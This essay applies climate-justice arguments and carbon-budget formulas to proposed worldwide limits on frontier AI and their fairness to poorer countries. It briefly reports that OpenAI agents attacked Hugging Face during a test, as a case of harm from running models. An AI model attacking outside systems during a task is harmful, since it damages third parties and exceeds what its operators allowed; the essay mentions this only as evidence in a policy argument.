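Carbon dioxide from Victorian mills is still warming the planet, but frontier AI has left nothing comparable. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did little damage, and its victim was an AI company in New York, so a country like Kenya has no loss to claim for. Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to lasting emissions because nobody can recall the copies. But poorer countries have mostly welcomed these models, which makes it awkward to complain about them.

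When AI does cause harm, the source may be easier to find than it is with climate change. Caney points out that nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so emitters as a group have to pay in proportion to what each emitted. The Hugging Face attack came from a test run by OpenAI, so the victim could sue OpenAI without having to establish what the United States owes other countries.

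The objections about the past are also much weaker for AI. Nearly everyone who built the frontier systems is alive, and the companies still exist. They can hardly say they didn't know about the risk, because in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If Caney's cut-off of 1990 has an equivalent for AI, it is 2023 at the latest. Some developers think these warnings are exaggerated, and they may be right, but they still know about the evidence they dispute.

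Knowing about a danger does not create a debt for damage that has not happened. Someone who fires a gun near a crowd and misses does not owe anyone for medical care, but he has to stop shooting. If the crowd had to build a wall to protect itself, he should also pay for the wall.

Caney similarly separates the cost of cutting emissions from the cost of adapting to warming. For AI, the first cost would include the products and profits developers give up and the pay of evaluators and inspectors. The second would include work such as a bank in Dhaka repairing its software faster because AI models have become good at finding flaws in it. Shue's first principle covers both if imposing a serious risk counts as imposing a cost. It should, since people pay to avoid such risks and nobody asked the bank's customers to accept this one.

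This is a fairly strong case for making developers bear the cost of their own restraint. A factory that has to fit a filter to its chimney normally can't charge its neighbours for it, even though they benefit. The same reasoning applies if developers object that everyone should contribute because a slower pace protects everyone.

### Those who gain and those who can afford it

The gains from frontier AI go largely to its developers, their investors and their suppliers, most of them in the United States. The rule that those who benefit should contribute also covers countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies make chipmaking machines and chips but train few frontier models. Under this rule, they would owe a contribution even on the view that only the developers created the danger.

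Rich countries can reply that poorer ones have gained too. They said the same about industrialisation, which produced medicines and machines that eventually reached everybody. Shue answered that poor countries had mostly paid for these things, often by going into debt. His answer works less well for AI, because millions of people in poorer countries use chatbots for free and can download Chinese models at no charge. These free benefits are still small compared with the profits, and a student in Lagos who uses a free chatbot for homework has not agreed to a risk of catastrophe.

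Ability to pay requires no argument about blame, so Washington might find it easier to accept, as it did at Rio. It would also require contributions from Norway and Switzerland, which are rich but have done little to create the risk. But Shue's principle applies only to parties already bound to take part in a common endeavour, and India's ministry denied that pacing should concern a country behind the frontier. If loss of control is mainly a worry of rich countries, Shue's example of the starving man supports India's position. If Amodei is right about the danger, though, India is also at risk and has its own reason to help.

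### Paying for a limit and being exempt from it

These rules all concern who should pay, and they do not show that a poorer country should be allowed to build a system too dangerous for anyone else to build. Climate policy does not need to separate the two questions, because letting Chad burn more diesel barely affects global temperature. With AI, one data centre might be enough to cause the harm that a cap was meant to prevent, and a company barred from training a model in California could look for a poor country that would allow it.

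In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, Carl Knight objects that Caney's account gives the poor very limited duties even for costs they created themselves. The objection is stronger for AI than for the climate. If a poor state sold the use of its territory to a reckless developer, its poverty would be a reason to help it pay for inspections but wouldn't justify letting the training go ahead. Shue rejects such an exemption for the climate as well. In an essay for the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015), he criticises both rich countries that deny their historical responsibility and those who assume a "license to develop in any manner one pleases".

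The fairest approach is probably to set one limit for all countries but divide the costs very unequally. A cap on AI would first require checking that nobody breaks it, which fits Caney's duty to build institutions against cheating. The United States and China could pay for most of this checking. Shue adds that people who lack essentials should not bear the costs "of even their own cooperation", so if a treaty required Kenya to inspect its data centres, richer states should pay the inspectors.

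Kenya would have a weaker claim to compensation for future models that nobody builds, just as it has little right to the models themselves. But Shue's guaranteed minimum does not depend on that claim. A government with hungry citizens could reasonably ask for help with food or clean water in return for its attention to AI, as it could ask for climate finance in return for cutting emissions.

### The small island states

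Some poorer countries in the climate talks wanted stricter limits. The Alliance of Small Island States, formed in 1990, represents countries in the Pacific, the Caribbean and elsewhere that rising seas could partly or wholly submerge. A few members, such as Singapore, are rich, but most are not. In 1994 the alliance proposed that industrialised countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below the 1990 level by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol later required cuts averaging about 5 per cent. The islands also campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C when most governments had settled on 2°C. According to IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* (2025), the International Court of Justice now treats 1.5°C as the primary agreed goal and notes that even this much warming is not considered safe.

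The 1994 proposal put the burden on rich countries, which other poorer countries also wanted. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, Tuvalu went further, calling for a binding agreement that would also cover large developing emitters. China and India opposed it. Tuvalu could have made every argument for lenient treatment, since it had emitted almost nothing and was much poorer than the countries whose emissions it feared. But it wanted other countries to stop endangering it without its consent, and it had little reason to care whether the emissions came from the United States or China.

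Money is a poor remedy for that complaint, because it can pay for sea walls and for moving people but cannot replace a country. The islands asked for prevention first, though they wanted compensation as well. When they joined the climate convention, several of them, including Nauru and Tuvalu, declared that they were not giving up any rights under the law of state responsibility. Any country that took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously would have even more reason to put prevention first, since there might be nobody left to pay or receive compensation.

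Poorer countries therefore never opposed emissions limits as a group. Each country's position depended on how much it stood to lose from climate change and how much it hoped to gain from fossil fuels. The same probably holds for AI. India has AI developers and hopes for more, which puts it closer to the large emitters of 2009 than to Tuvalu. A country with no AI industry and weak computer defences would lose less from a cap and might be in more danger without one. In 2022 a criminal gang's ransomware disrupted so many public services in Costa Rica that the president declared a national emergency, and AI that finds software flaws could make such attacks easier.

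No group of poorer countries played the role in the September 2026 dispute that island states have played in climate talks. Even Ramaphosa, who came nearest, did not ask for a slower pace. One reason may be that island governments can already measure rising seas, while the worst dangers of AI are still forecasts. Another may be that a catastrophe of the kind Amodei describes would hit California as well as Kenya, so no country stands out as especially exposed, as Tuvalu does with climate change. Many governments also have not yet taken a position. The best-known replies came from BRICS members, including China and India, which have AI companies to protect, so those replies are poor evidence of what Fiji or Malawi would want.

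## Can AI capability be shared out like a carbon budget?

In climate talks, poorer countries can put a number on their claims. Scientists estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a chosen level, and a formula divides that total among countries. If advanced AI had a similar total, Kenya or India could claim part of it, and a limit on AI would set an amount for all countries to share.

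### Why there is a carbon budget

Warming depends on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total, and hardly at all on when or where they emitted it. Part of every tonne stays in the air for thousands of years. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the carbon dioxide already there absorbs much of the radiation that the gas can absorb. But the oceans take up a smaller part of each extra tonne emitted, leaving more in the air, and these effects roughly cancel out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes causes about 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

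The remaining budget follows from that ratio:

remaining budget = (chosen limit − warming so far − warming expected from other gases) ÷ warming per tonne

Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), a yearly scientific update. That leaves 0.13°C before 1.5°C, which would allow about 290 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if nothing else caused warming. Methane and other gases reduce that amount. The same project's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026) estimates that 130 billion tonnes were left at the start of 2026, about three years of emissions. The latest figure, in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), is 150 billion tonnes, with emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes expected in 2026.

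Both figures depend on how much risk people accept. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that emitting another 130 billion tonnes would leave a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C, while an 83 per cent chance would allow only 30 billion. Scientists also revise the estimates as the science changes. People had emitted about 42 billion tonnes over the previous year, but the estimate stayed at 130 billion because human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected.

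### Two ways to divide it

In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi argued that everyone on Earth has an equal claim to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions. There are two main ways to turn this idea into national shares. The simpler one ignores the past:

country's share = its share of world population × remaining budget

India had 1.452 billion people in 2025, according to EDGAR's *Country Fact Sheet*, or about 17.6 per cent of the world's population. Dividing 150 billion tonnes by population would give India 26 billion, about eight years of its fossil emissions at the 2025 rate. The United States would get about 6 billion, enough for little more than a year.

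The other formula treats past and future emissions as one pool, gives everyone an equal part of the whole, and then subtracts what each country has already used:

country's claim = its share of world population × (all past emissions + remaining budget) − its own past emissions

Carbon Brief's *World’s biggest historic polluter* puts emissions between 1850 and 2025 at 2,651 billion tonnes, including those from clearing forests. Adding the 150 billion tonnes that remain gives a total of 2,801 billion to share out. An equal share per person would give India 493 billion. Climate Change Tracker's *India's Historic Contribution to Global Warming (1850-2024)* estimates that India has used about 92 billion, or about 3.5 per cent of the world's past emissions. India could therefore claim about 400 billion tonnes more, which is over two and a half times the remaining 150 billion.

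| | Share of world population | Past emissions (billion tonnes) | Equal share of what is left | Equal share of everything, minus past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.6% | 92 | 26 | about 400 |
| China | 17.2% | 345 | 26 | about 140 |
| European Union | 5.5% | 318 | 8 | about −160 |
| United States | 4.3% | over 530 | 6 | below −400 |

These are rough figures. The yearly data in Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) add up to about 2,750 billion tonnes by 2024, which would raise India's claim to nearly 420 billion. Leaving out forests has a larger effect. The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026) puts India's fossil emissions at 66 billion tonnes and America's at 435 billion. On that basis, India's claim falls to about 285 billion, still nearly twice the remaining budget. The claim would fit within the budget only under a looser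 temperature limit. The Global Carbon Project estimated in January 2026 that 1,055 billion tonnes were left for 2°C. India's claim would then be about 560 billion, more than half of that budget.

All the claims under the historical formula add up to exactly the remaining budget, so India's claim to 400 billion tonnes is matched by other countries' debts. The United States cannot repay its debt in kind, because it would have to stop emitting at once and then remove hundreds of billions of tonnes from the air. The Global Carbon Project reports that each year, new removal methods, which exclude planting trees, offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions. The only alternative is to pay in money. Even if India could use the entire remaining budget, it would be about 250 billion tonnes short of its claim. At an illustrative price of $100 a tonne, that shortfall comes to $25 trillion.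 In 2024, rich countries agreed to a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035 for all developing countries together.

No American government would sign a treaty on those terms, and an Indian government has little reason to accept a formula that ignores past emissions. The Paris Agreement avoids the problem by letting each country choose its own pledge. India can still use its unmet claim to argue for finance and more time to cut emissions, but the formula cannot determine how much of either India gets.

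### Objections to equal shares per head

The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, objects that the climate responds to total emissions, not emissions per person. That is true, but it only determines the size of the budget. How to divide the budget is a moral question, and any division with the same total has the same effect on the climate. The centre's better point is that measures of responsibility vary widely. Its 2026 working paper, *comparative analysis greenhouse gas emissions developed and developing countries*, finds that developed countries account for about half of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850, more if only carbon dioxide counts, and much less if counting starts in 1990. Negotiators can pick the start date and the gases that suit their country. India's share of past emissions, for example, rises from 3.5 per cent to about 5 per cent when methane and other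 gases are included.

Caney objected in a 2012 article, *Just Emissions*, that people need heat, food and transport, not emissions for their own sake. Someone in a cold country without rivers for hydropower may need to emit more to live decently than someone in a mild country with many rivers, so equal shares of emissions can leave people with unequal lives.

Posner and Weisbach reject equal shares per person because population is a poor measure of need. If countries could sell their unused shares, China would receive far more money than Malawi, whose people are much poorer. The money would also go to governments, which might not pass it on. A formula based on future populations would reward countries for population growth.

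China's rise makes this harder. In *Justice in climate cooperation*, Desai (2025) wants to restore differentiated responsibilities based on current emissions per head, and notes that China's grew from 2.9 tonnes in 1995 to 8.4 tonnes in 2023. India's fossil emissions are about 2.2 tonnes per head, so his rule would keep India's duties light while adding to China's. China would fare better under a measure based on past emissions per person. Carbon Brief's *China’s emissions have now caused more global warming than EU* reports that China's total past emissions have overtaken the EU's but are still only 227 tonnes per person, against 682 in the EU.

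These serious objections are all about how to divide the budget. All sides accept that a tonne emitted in Mumbai warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Houston, and that half as many tonnes use up half as much of the budget.

### How AI risk adds up

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods, which benefit every country once they exist, by what it takes to supply them. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007) he describes five types:

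- Single best effort: one country or group can supply the good for everyone, as with deflecting an asteroid.
- Weakest link: the result depends on whoever does least, as with wiping out a disease.
- Aggregate effort: the result depends on the total of what all countries do, as with cutting greenhouse gases.
- Mutual restraint: countries must all refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons.
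- Coordination: countries need to follow the same standard, for example in measuring time.

Climate protection can tolerate exemptions because it depends on the world's total emissions. A country that emitted 10 million tonnes a year for fifty years would warm the planet by about 0.0002°C. A ban on building dangerous AI requires every country to comply, because a single country that doesn't can still build the system that causes the catastrophe.

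The global smallpox campaign shows how a weakest-link problem can be solved fairly without exempting poor countries. Eradication required eliminating the virus even in Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977, however little the country could afford to spend. Foreign donors paid about a third of the campaign's cost, and rich countries benefited because they could stop vaccinating their own people.

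Some problems in AI safety depend more on the single best effort than on the weakest link. If one laboratory found a reliable way to control very capable models and published it, everyone could use it, and poorer countries would not have to contribute much. But a developer who ignored the published method would still be a danger to everyone else.

Suppose *n* developers build systems past a danger line, meaning a level of capability at which a system could cause a worldwide catastrophe. Each has a chance *p* of causing one, and the chances are independent. Each developer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, so they all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The total risk is therefore:

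1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2 per cent, one developer creates a 2 per cent risk and ten together create a risk of about 18 per cent. The numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the true value of *p*.

At first, the risks add up much like tonnes of carbon, with each new developer adding a little under 2 percentage points of risk. But if governments somehow agreed to accept a total risk of 5 per cent, there would be room for only two developers, because a third would bring the risk to nearly 6 per cent. Two permits are too few to share among almost 200 countries, and an Indian villager would gain little from owning a tiny fraction of one.

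Developers also differ in how much risk they pose. If nine careful developers each have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 4 per cent. Adding one reckless developer with a 10 per cent chance raises it to 14 per cent. An exemption for countries with few AI developers could therefore greatly increase the total risk if a single reckless developer used it.

### When the risks are not independent

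Developers copy one another's methods, buy the same chips and train on much of the same text. If they all share a hidden flaw, their systems will tend to fail together or not at all. If ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is between 2 per cent, if they always fail together, and 20 per cent, if no two ever do.

*p* may well not stay at 2 per cent as *n* grows. Ten rivals in a race might each skip safety tests that a single developer would run, which would raise *p*. Systems might also help one another. Earlier developers could instead build defences that make later ones less dangerous, or have a small accident that frightens everybody into being careful. The formula also leaves out time. If the 2 per cent applied every year, two developers would reach a risk of about 33 per cent in ten years.

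The case against exemptions still holds after most of these corrections. Where all the systems share one flaw, an extra developer adds little risk, so exempting that developer does less harm. But a government would have to know that the developer's systems had the same flaw as the others and no new ones, which it could hardly know in advance.

### Exempt countries and relocated work

An exemption can also lead developers to move banned work to the exempt country, just as companies facing carbon limits may make cement or aluminium in a country without them. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that this leakage offset about 5 to 20 per cent of the cuts that rich countries made under the Kyoto Protocol. Most of the benefit of those cuts therefore remained, whereas a developer that moves its one banned training run to an exempt country cancels the whole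 benefit of the ban.

Computing can move quickly between countries. China cracked down on bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of specialised chips, in the spring of 2021. By August neighbouring Kazakhstan had about 18 per cent of the world's mining, second only to the United States. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity that winter. A frontier AI developer would need more expensive chips, more engineers and better data links than the miners did. Most poor countries could not supply the power, but the developer would need only one that could. The host would collect some rent and taxes, and people in every other country would share the danger.

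### Running models and training them

Running an existing model is much more like emitting carbon. Every answer takes some chip time, which can be counted and divided. The IndiaAI Mission's 9.3 million hours of chip time come to about 23 seconds per Indian. If governments divided the world's compute equally per person, the American share would fall from the 74 per cent in the White House figure to about 4 per cent, and India's would rise to nearly 18 per cent.

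Even for chip time, only the simpler carbon formula applies, the one that does not subtract past use. A company that ran a chatbot in 2024 did not use up any of 2026's chip time. There is also no fixed total to divide, because factories can make more chips. Rationing would make sense only if chips stayed scarce or a treaty capped their production.

Governments could share out compute per head only if it were used to run harmless models and a separate ban stopped anyone training models past the danger line. Running a model can be dangerous too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when the company was running a model rather than training it, and a thousand copies of a dangerous model may do more damage than one. Developers also use finished models to write code and produce data for the next ones. The chips that run models can usually train them too, so if India received 18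 per cent of the world's compute for its clinics and schools, it could put much of it into one enormous training run.

Training that could produce a dangerous system cannot be shared out per head. A country could be given a fifth of the chip time, but if it used that time to build a dangerous system, the full risk of catastrophe would follow. If the limit is set in the right place, every country's share of training beyond it is zero.

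### Does a common limit already favour poorer countries?

Supporters of a worldwide cap can reply that poorer countries don't need a ration or an exemption, because the cap favours countries that are far below it. A Kenyan company could keep making larger models for years and move closer to the leaders while the cap held the leaders back. Its progress also wouldn't reduce what Bangladesh could build, whereas under a carbon budget one country's extra emissions leave less for the others.

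An early proposal allows a test of this reply. Miotti (2023), then at the London AI company Conjecture, drafted a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Every state would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations, whether for civilian or military use. Developers of systems above 10^21 operations would have to follow safety rules. The treaty would also ban human-level AI however little compute it took. The duties are the same for all states, and the only concession that might help poorer ones is a promise to work in good faith on spreading the benefits of safe AI.

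In 2023 the cap would have fallen mainly on the leaders. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, which was below the cap, but outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, some twenty times the cap. The ban also covered possessing and using such systems, so American companies would have lost their best models. A cap on new training alone would have let them keep the advantage they had already gained.

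Three years later, the same cap would restrict many more countries. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A thousand of them would reach the cap of 10^24 operations in about 29 days, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 per chip per hour. IndiaAI's 9.3 million hours would cover thirteen such runs if they were all on H100s. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took more than three times the amount allowed, and Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model would probably exceed it too. The cap would therefore restrict India even though it is still behind the frontier.

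How much a common limit favours poorer countries therefore depends on how high it is. A cap near today's frontier leaves them a lot of room to advance, but it is also more dangerous if the frontier is already unsafe. A low cap soon constrains even countries that have never been near the frontier. Room below the cap also does little for countries that lack the chips, electricity or engineers to use it, such as Malawi.

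### A fixed cap when training gets cheaper

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 will cause about as much warming as one emitted in 1990, but the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year because researchers keep finding better methods. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, though the halving time could have been anywhere from five to fourteen months.

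If that rate continued, a fixed cap would allow steadily more capable systems. Suppose training a dangerous system would have taken 10^26 operations in late 2023, a hundred times Miotti's cap. The compute needed would fall below the cap after about six and a half halvings, in the spring of 2028. Until then, a poorer country would benefit, since it could train better models each year without breaking the treaty. After that, anyone could lawfully build the system the treaty was meant to prevent. The treaty's separate ban on human-level AI would still apply, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can decide whether a model is human-level.

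Miotti's draft states that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, and it requires governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. To hold capability where it was in 2023, governments would have to lower the cap to 10^22 operations by the spring of 2028. A university in Nairobi could own ten H100s, which could perform that many operations in a month.

The university could still build anything the cap had allowed in 2023, for much less money, but it could not use better methods to build more capable systems. Inspectors would also have to look for small groups of chips in many countries that had nothing to inspect when they signed. A limit on capability would not need constant lowering, though developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Under either kind of limit, Kenya's government would need a say in the yearly reviews, because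 a later cap could restrict its researchers even if the first one did not.

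## Would limits cost poorer countries development, or only access?

A cap that leaves Kenya room to catch up could still harm it badly if it blocks systems that would have treated its sick or taught its children. The cap would do little harm if Kenyans could not have used those systems for years anyway, or could get most of the benefits from systems they already have. Climate negotiators faced a similar problem, because some emissions keep people alive and others only make rich people's lives more comfortable.

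### Subsistence and luxury emissions

In the early 1990s many economists wanted to cut emissions wherever it cost least. Shue objected in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) that this ignored what the emissions were for. Methane from a rice paddy that grows a family's only food would count the same as exhaust from a sports car driven as a hobby. *Prof Henry Shue* (PTRG, 2017), a report of a talk he gave in Edinburgh, defines subsistence emissions as those necessary to secure the basic right to subsistence, and luxury emissions as those above a minimally adequate level.

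Shue later explained in *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* that he devised the distinction in 1992 to protect people who could afford no energy except fossil fuels. He worried that cap-and-trade schemes would price them out. Under these schemes, governments limit the number of emission permits and let people trade them, so the owner of the sports car can outbid the farmer. Now that clean energy can be as cheap as coal, Shue prefers to distinguish subsistence energy from luxury energy.

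Running AI models creates a similar conflict. A midwife in rural Kenya who asks a chatbot about a bleeding patient and a teenager in Ohio who wants a picture of his cat both use time on AI chips. If governments taxed that time heavily, or limited how many chips factories could make, the teenager would probably outbid the midwife. Shue's objection applies directly to such measures. It has much less force against a ban on training a new frontier model, because nobody depends on that model yet.

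### Is AI an input like energy?

Rich countries all use a lot of energy. Britain uses roughly 4,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person a year, which is fairly low for a rich country, and Nigeria uses under 200. Part of the difference is an effect of wealth, because rich people buy things like air conditioners, but no country has become rich on as little energy as Nigeria uses.

South Korea, Singapore and Poland all became rich without AI, which shows that a country can develop without it, at least while the routes they took remain open. AI may still be enormously useful, as antibiotics were, even though Victorian Britain, like these countries, had no choice but to do without.

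The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* nevertheless classes AI with steam power and electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. The Bank thinks AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, because it supplies skills that take generations to train. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in 2019, compared with a world average of 16.7. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with 15 in high-income countries.

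The World Bank cites less dramatic growth figures. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year in developing countries, and from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in advanced economies. Over ten years, that would make developing economies about 8 per cent larger than otherwise, and advanced ones about 26 per cent larger. The Bank also concedes that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth, or improving public services at scale, is hard to find. If these estimates are roughly right, rich countries would lose more growth than poor ones by doing without AI altogether, which no serious proposal for restraint would require.

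### Four kinds of loss

A limit on AI can cost people something in four ways:

- Withdrawal: they lose a system they already use.
- Higher prices: the system still exists, but fewer of them can afford it.
- Delay: a better system arrives later than it would have.
- Permanent absence: nobody ever builds the better system.

Proposals to restrain AI differ a good deal in which of these losses they cause.

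| Form of restraint | Withdrawal | Higher prices | Delay | Permanent absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide cap on new training only | No | Perhaps | Yes | Only if governments keep lowering the cap |
| Miotti's draft treaty of 2023, which also bans use | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, for human-level AI |
| Permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence | No | No | Perhaps | Yes, for superintelligence |
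| Slower pace at the leading firms | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Export controls on chips | Perhaps | Yes, in the countries they cover | Yes, in those countries | No |
| Cutting foreigners off from a model | Yes, for foreigners | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |

A worldwide cap on new training would leave every current model in use. It might make some of them cheaper for a while, because developers could use chips reserved for training to serve customers instead. In the longer run it could keep prices up, because the cost of using advanced models has fallen considerably partly as a result of developers training smaller models that do nearly as well as older large ones. A cap set well above those smaller models would let that continue.

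Export controls on chips hurt existing users more than they appear to. A hospital in a country under such controls can keep running a downloaded model on the chips it has, but it can't easily replace chips that wear out or buy more when other departments want the model too. The country can rent chips abroad if the controls allow it. Otherwise, it may lack the chips to run models it is allowed to use.

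As training gets cheaper, a fixed cap only delays a given level of capability, and it becomes a permanent ban only if governments keep lowering it. A country loses two years of benefits under a two-year delay, but it goes on losing them every year for as long as a ban lasts.

### How far a withdrawal would set users back

When the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5, they could still use open-weight models. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports a comparison of each country's best model with the frontier that puts China 5.3 months behind. 80,000 Hours estimated six and a half months. Both figures are for the best Chinese models, open or closed, but Chinese companies publish the weights of most of them. In late 2025, Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated that open-weight models from all countries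 lagged by about three months on average. On these figures, a clinic in Nairobi that lost every American model would have to use models three to seven months behind the frontier.

This makes withdrawal by a single government a fairly small loss if the alternatives stay open, but they may not. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models with open releases has fallen steadily since 2020. Downloading a large open-weight model is free, but running it requires a server with several expensive chips, or a company that rents one out. A lag given in months is also usually based on tests of general ability, so it is a poor guide to how well a model answers a question in Luo.

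A common cap on training could improve poorer countries' access to the best models. Countries that rely on open-weight models are always behind at present. Under a cap, other developers could catch up with the leaders, and some of them would probably release their weights. Poorer countries would then soon have the best models anyone was allowed to train, unless the treaty also restricted the release of weights, which governments worried about misuse might well want.

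### What holds back the AI that already exists

Poorer countries use far less of the AI already on sale. The World Bank reports that by April 2025 nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income ones and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. Microsoft, which counts users of AI tools generally, finds a smaller but widening gap, with 24.7 per cent of working-age people using them in the Global North and 14.1 per cent in the Global South. But the "Global South" includes countries as different as Malaysia and Malawi, so the average hides the places where almost nobody uses AI.

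AI has still spread unusually fast. Lower-income countries took up the steam engine about 80 years after high-income ones, electricity about 40 years after, and computers and the internet about 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

The World Bank asked firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand why they did not use AI or did not use it more. The most common answers were that they didn't know enough about it and that it cost too much. They could also have said that AI had not met their expectations, but this was not among the main reasons. Basic services are a bigger obstacle in the poorest places. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no regular electricity, two-thirds have no consistent internet access, and 89 per cent of the region's ten-year-olds can't read a simple text.

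Other researchers also describe obstacles to using AI in poorer countries. In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 report for the American think tank New America, Kapur and Rosenberg draw on interviews, surveys and case studies to argue that the gap between what AI can do and what it is doing matters more than progress at the frontier. They blame the gap on scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* concentrates on government purchasing. Officials struggle to judge the quality of AI products and have bad memories of earlier technology that never worked or that tied them to one supplier. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, thinks heavily indebted countries have little money for expensive AI industries, but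 that better governance and business conditions would let firms use existing AI.

A better model would not remove any of these obstacles, with the partial exception of language. According to the report that THE Journal describes, AI use is lower in countries whose main languages have little digital text, even after allowing for income. Better models might work with less text, but so might smaller models built for those languages, which a frontier cap would not restrict.

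### Two trials with GPT-4

Two randomised trials in Africa give some idea of what people gain from using AI, which surveys can't show. Both trials used GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in March 2023.

The World Bank ran the better-known trial in 2024 in Edo State, Nigeria. Researchers randomly chose several hundred first-year senior secondary students from among volunteers and gave them six weeks of after-school English lessons with an AI tutor while teachers were in the room. These students scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the other volunteers on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English alone was 0.23, enough to lift an average student above about 59 per cent of the comparison group.

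People usually quote the trial's result as one and a half to two years of schooling in six weeks. That sounds larger than it is, because students in such schools normally learn little in a year. The stronger students gained the most. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of more time with a teacher.

In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) tested AI advice on 640 small-business owners over five months. About half could ask an AI mentor questions on WhatsApp, and the rest got an ordinary business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15 per cent better, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. According to the World Bank, stronger businesses were better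 at choosing which advice to follow.

Rori, a cheaper programme in Ghana, did better with weaker infrastructure. It tutors students in mathematics by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced nearly a year's worth of learning, at about $5 per student.

The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny published a column that uses the Edo trial to argue that AI should not be slowed down because much of the harm would fall on the poorest. The trial is weak evidence for that conclusion, since its students learned from a 2023 model, and a cap on new training would still let every school in Nigeria use that model or a much better one. After the trial, Nigerian students lacked somebody to pay for electricity, computers and teachers' overtime.

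### The case that a delay costs little

If governments stopped frontier training tomorrow, poorer countries could still spend years putting current models to use. They could translate teaching materials, connect schools and train nurses. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). The Bank says in its report that AI's benefits to them will depend less on how capable it becomes than on how widely, effectively and responsibly people use it.

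Small improvements to old technology can also bring large gains. In Mali, making an app for community health workers more reliable, which required no new AI model, more than doubled the chance that they completed the minimum number of home visits.

A slower pace might even help governments learn what works. The World Bank counts 9,762 studies of AI in digital health. Only 17 of them give causal evidence from poor settings on how tools for frontline staff affect health, quality of care or efficiency. By the time researchers publish a trial, the model they tested is usually out of date. If models changed every three years instead of every few months, a health ministry could buy the same product that researchers had tested.

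However, Gill and the Bank advise poorer countries to adapt models that others build. They assume that others will keep building them, and they were not discussing a cap.

### The case that the poorest lose most

The opposing argument is that more capable AI might remove many of these obstacles. To use current AI well, people need to be able to read, phrase a question well and recognise a bad answer, and they need a good internet connection. Poor people often lack these things. A more capable system might talk to farmers in their own language over an ordinary phone line, ask them the right questions and detect when they had misunderstood. In the Kenyan trial, the struggling owners did worse when they took hard problems to GPT-4. A better adviser might have solved those problems or advised the owners to change nothing.

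The same could be true of the cost of adapting AI. A medical tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from rich countries. Correcting that now takes programmers and local records. Coding assistants already let people with little training build applications, and their successors might let a nurse working alone adapt a tool over a weekend. More capable AI would then replace some of the skills that poorer countries would otherwise have to wait for.

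Rich people also have more substitutes for AI. Someone in Zurich who can't consult an AI doctor will see a human one, whereas someone in rural Chad may see nobody. The essay *AI and the Future of Development* suggests that AI could deliver education, health care and energy so cheaply that poor countries would reach much higher living standards without a matching rise in GDP. If so, the poorest people would have the most to gain.

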